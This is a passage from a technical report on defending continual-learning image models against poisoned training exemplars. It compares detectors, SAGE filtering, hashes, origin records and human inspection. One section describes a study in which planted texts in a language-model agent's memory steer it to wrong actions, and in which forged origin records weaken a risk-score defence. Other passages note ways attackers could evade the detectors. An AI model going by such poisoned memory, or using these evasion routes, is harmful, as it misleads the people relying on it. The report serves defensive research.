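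A false alarm is harmful in class-incremental learning because the learner loses every class in the task. In the running example, with the second task as the trusted one, a 2% error rate gives about a one-in-six chance of mistakenly discarding at least one of the eight later tasks. With the 75th percentile, the chance is 83%.

The detector is best suited to poison that changes most of a task's data. If an attacker mislabels 100 of 5,000 images, those images contribute only 2% of each average, and the attack could probably go undetected. An attacker who supplies the trusted task could also raise the threshold for all the other tasks.

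### Comparing one task with the next

A large change in the weights is ambiguous. The new task may be poisoned, or it may be clean and pulling the model back from earlier poison. Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification to tell these cases apart. It applies to regularization-based learners, which fit the new data while penalizing movement away from the previous weights:

$$w_t = \underset{w}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;\left[L_t(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(w - w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w - w_{t-1})\right]$$

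Here $L_t(w)$ is the average loss on the examples of task $t$, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the penalty in each direction. Write $h_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$ for the change that task $t$ makes to the weights. The detection score combines the last two changes:

$$d_t = \left\lVert B_t h_t - C_t h_{t-1}\right\rVert$$

The matrices $B_t$ and $C_t$ cancel the effect of $w_{t-2}$, and with it the influence of all tasks before the last two.

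For a linear model with a single weight, the score reduces to $|u_t - u_{t-1}|$, where $u_t$ is the weight that best fits task $t$ alone. Suppose the best fit for clean tasks is 10, earlier poison has pushed the weight to 30, and training on each task moves the weight halfway to that task's best fit. Two clean tasks take the weight to 20 and then to 15. Both changes are large, but the score is 0 because the two tasks have the same best fit. If the second task were poisoned and had a best fit of 30, the score would be 20.

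When the score is too high, the published algorithm discards both of the latest updates, since it can't tell which task was poisoned. Hu and Duan prove that this protects the learner under the following assumptions:

- The model is linear and uses squared error, and all tasks share the same true weights, which are bounded in size.
- Ordinary errors in the labels average zero, are independent and have the same variance in every task.
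- The attacker changes only the labels, by any amount, in a number of tasks $K$ that does not grow with the total number $T$.
- For every direction in the space of weights, a fixed share of the tasks carries information about it.
- The learner uses a particular penalty built from the data of earlier tasks, and a threshold that gives a false alarm anywhere in a clean sequence with probability at most $\delta$.

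The expected squared error in the final weights is then of order $K^2/(\delta T)$, which approaches zero as tasks accumulate.

Class-incremental learning violates the assumption that all tasks share the same true weights. Each task introduces different classes, so the best weights differ even between clean tasks, and the score could be high without an attack. The theorem also bounds the overall error in the weights, but an attack on one class may need only a small change to a few of them.

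Hu and Duan's experiments avoid the first problem because their new tasks did not bring new classes. They randomly divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images each and poisoned ten tasks per dataset. The method detected all ten attacks on each dataset, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a clean run. However, the CIFAR-100 attack added 10 to each of an image's 768 features, which is much cruder than mislabelling a few pictures.

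An attacker who knows of the check and supplies several tasks in a row could shift the data a little each time, so that neighbouring tasks always seem to agree. Hu and Duan's second defence, meant for attacks on nearly every task, adjusts $H_t$ to make the most sensitive directions harder to disturb. It assumes that the poison is limited in size and averages zero, but the poison doesn't average zero in an attack that pushes one class steadily towards a chosen label.

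Exact verification also requires a lot of storage, because the full matrix for the 11.2-million-parameter network mentioned earlier would have about 125 trillion entries. For CIFAR-10, Hu and Duan kept only the diagonal, which reduces the storage to a few numbers per weight.

### When the learner selects exemplars

A check between training and selection can keep poison out of the memory even if the poison has already affected the weights. Two such methods discussed earlier, Self-Purified Replay and PuriDivER, were built for accidental label errors. Self-Purified Replay learns features without using the labels, then links images that share a label and have similar features. It is more likely to select images with strong links to the rest of their class. PuriDivER, by Bang and colleagues, also trains differently on stored images whose labels seem doubtful.

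Self-Purified Replay caught 96% of accidental label errors, but it may catch fewer deliberate ones. At that rate, if 100 of the 500 images labelled $d$ were really pictures of $c$, four would remain. But accidental errors usually come from many classes, while the attacker's 100 images all show the same one, so they would be strongly linked to each other and could look like a genuine variety of $d$. Altered images with correct labels are even harder to detect, because these methods look for labels that do not fit. The filtering also leaves the memory less varied.

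A different approach compares each image with a few that an expert has already examined. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 22 such examples for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 to compute features in which similar images lie close together. For a new image $i$, the method SAGE estimates the probability of poison as

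$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $G$ is the set of verified examples, $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The scale $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. The two poisons have to outweigh 20 clean images, so the new image must be clearly more similar to the poisons.

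In the tests, 500 of 50,000 training images were altered under correct labels to make the model misclassify one chosen image. These are the results for one of the attacks, gradient matching, at a medium strength:

| Defence | Poisons removed | All images removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
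| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN removes an image when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Meta-Sift tries to select a clean subset, and EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from those of the other images.

SAGE found far more poison than the others, but its effect on the attack is less certain. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%, and accuracy fell by almost as much as with SAGE. Something else in the retraining probably lowered both figures. Removing the same number of random images would have tested this. When the victim started from a pretrained network, SAGE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points.

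If SAGE made mistakes at the same rate on the 2,000 exemplars of the running example, it would discard about 11 to 20 genuine ones. Its main difficulty is that it requires confirmed poisons. If 1% of images are poisoned, an expert choosing images at random has to examine about 200 to find two. In the earlier example with 25 poisoned images, the memory holds only one of them on average after the tenth task.

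SAGE also ignores the class label when it compares images. A real picture of $c$ labelled $d$ looks just like any clean picture of $c$, so SAGE would probably miss it. Deep k-NN suits this case better, but it can fail when the planted pictures outnumber the exemplars. During the fourth task, 100 pictures of $c$ labelled $d$ would outnumber the 66 or 67 exemplars labelled $c$, so most of a planted picture's neighbours could carry the wrong label too.

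An attacker could try to evade SAGE by making the poisoned images differ from one another, so that confirming two of them reveals little about the rest. Han, Atefi and colleagues expect this would weaken each image's effect but did not test it. They also did not test what happens when the expert mistakes a poisoned image for a clean one.

### While exemplars are in storage

An owner might count the exemplars of each class to check for changes. This can reveal a missing image, or a group of images moved from one label to another. It can't reveal an overwritten image or a swap of labels between two images, because neither changes any count. It also misses poisoned images that were selected as exemplars, because they fill part of their class's normal quota.

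A cryptographic hash is a better safeguard against tampering. It is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The learner can record a hash when it selects an exemplar and check it before each replay. The hash should cover the image, its label and its place in the herding list, since an attacker may gain from changing any of them. For 2,000 exemplars, 32-byte hashes take up 64 kilobytes, compared with about 6 megabytes for the images, and they do not affect clean accuracy.

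Hashes of the stored images would expose the memory attacks of Ariffin and colleagues if the attacker could not rewrite the hashes too. The owner therefore has to keep the hashes where an attacker with write access to the memory cannot change them. Hashes do not protect against an image that was poisoned before the learner selected it, because the hash would be computed from the poisoned image.

Records of origin offer a partial defense by showing who supplied each image, when and for which task. If an owner stops trusting a supplier, the learner can drop all of that supplier's exemplars at once. The owner could also limit each supplier's share of a class, although this fails when a single supplier provides the whole class.

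In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how much origin checks help in a different kind of memory. Their language-model agents store short texts about past tasks and retrieve them for new ones. These texts are not training exemplars, and the model's weights never change. The attacker plants texts that look useful but steer the agent towards a wrong action.

One system scores each text by its expected value minus its expected harm, divided by its size. The harm term includes a risk score based on where the text came from, how often the agent has reinforced it and whether it reads like an instruction. Attacks succeeded about 80% of the time without the risk score, whether the attacker planted two texts or fifteen, and none succeeded with it. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 60.5% with the risk score and 60.4% without it.

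The protection weakened when the attacker forged the records to make planted texts look like the agent's own, and the attack's success rate reached 30% with fifteen texts. Wu and colleagues also found that a filter based on usefulness alone gave no protection, because the attacker writes the texts to look useful. Herding may have a similar weakness if an attacker can make poisoned images look typical.

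The result may not fully apply to training images. An agent can trust its own experience more than outside text, but a learner may get all its images from outside. The risk score also depends partly on whether a text resembles an instruction, and a poisoned image may have no equally obvious feature.

### Looking at the images

A small memory makes it practical for a person to check every exemplar. At five seconds an image, the 2,000 exemplars of the running example take just under three hours, compared with about 69 hours for all 50,000 training images. After the fourth task, only the 500 new exemplars need checking, which takes about 42 minutes. The owner can use hashes to confirm that the older ones have not changed.

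Inspecting stored images by eye works well for finding wrong labels. Anyone can see that a picture of a car does not belong under "rose", although an otter labelled "seal" is harder to spot in a photograph only 32 pixels wide. Moles still pass inspection, so an attacker who expects one would choose moles or subtle alterations.

People are poor at finding poisoned exemplars whose images have been altered but whose labels have not. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators looked at the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of such poisons. At that rate, an inspector would find one or two of ten, and the owner would wrongly trust the rest. This is dangerous if the owner uses the memory as a clean reference for other checks. In the same research, one poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance.

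### After training

Once the owner has identified a poisoned exemplar, the repair depends on how the learner assigns labels. iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose average exemplar features are closest, so the owner can delete the poisoned exemplar and recompute the average immediately. Deletion does not undo any damage to the learned features. The owner can also search for poisoned exemplars by leaving out each one in turn and checking whether accuracy on trusted images improves. But one exemplar usually moves the average too little for 100 test images to show the difference, and an attacker can spread the effect over several exemplars.

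Restoring a copy of the network saved before the poison arrived removes that damage. Saving a copy after each task takes about 45 megabytes per task for a network of 11.2 million parameters. But if the poison came in the fourth task and the owner finds it after the tenth, the network must return to its state after the third and relearn seven tasks. Unless the owner kept the original data elsewhere, only the exemplars are available for retraining.

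Training a new network on the cleaned memory alone would remove all influence of the deleted images. The clean runs by Pawlak and colleagues suggest roughly how much accuracy this would lose. With 2,000 exemplars, ordinary replay reached 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and 47.4% on CIFAR-100, while GDumb, which always trains a new network on the memory alone, reached 66.9% and 20.4%. An owner would lose much accuracy on every class to repair one, and any poison that escaped detection would still be in the training data.

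### Which defences have faced poisoned exemplars

None of the experiments described in this section tested a defence on a memory of training exemplars that an attacker had deliberately poisoned:

| Defence | Tested with an exemplar memory? | Tested against deliberate poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Purified Replay and PuriDivER | Yes | No, only label errors without an attacker |
| Detector of Pawlak and colleagues | No | Yes, blurred tasks |
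| Task-to-task verification | No, iCaRL served only as an undefended comparison | Yes, shifted tasks |
| SAGE | No, ordinary training sets | Yes, altered images |
| Origin checks of Wu and colleagues | No, a memory of texts | Yes, planted texts |

This report has no such tests of hashes, memory inspection or repair after training. The main uncertainty with hashes is whether an attacker can access the records, while with inspection and repair it is how much poison they would miss.
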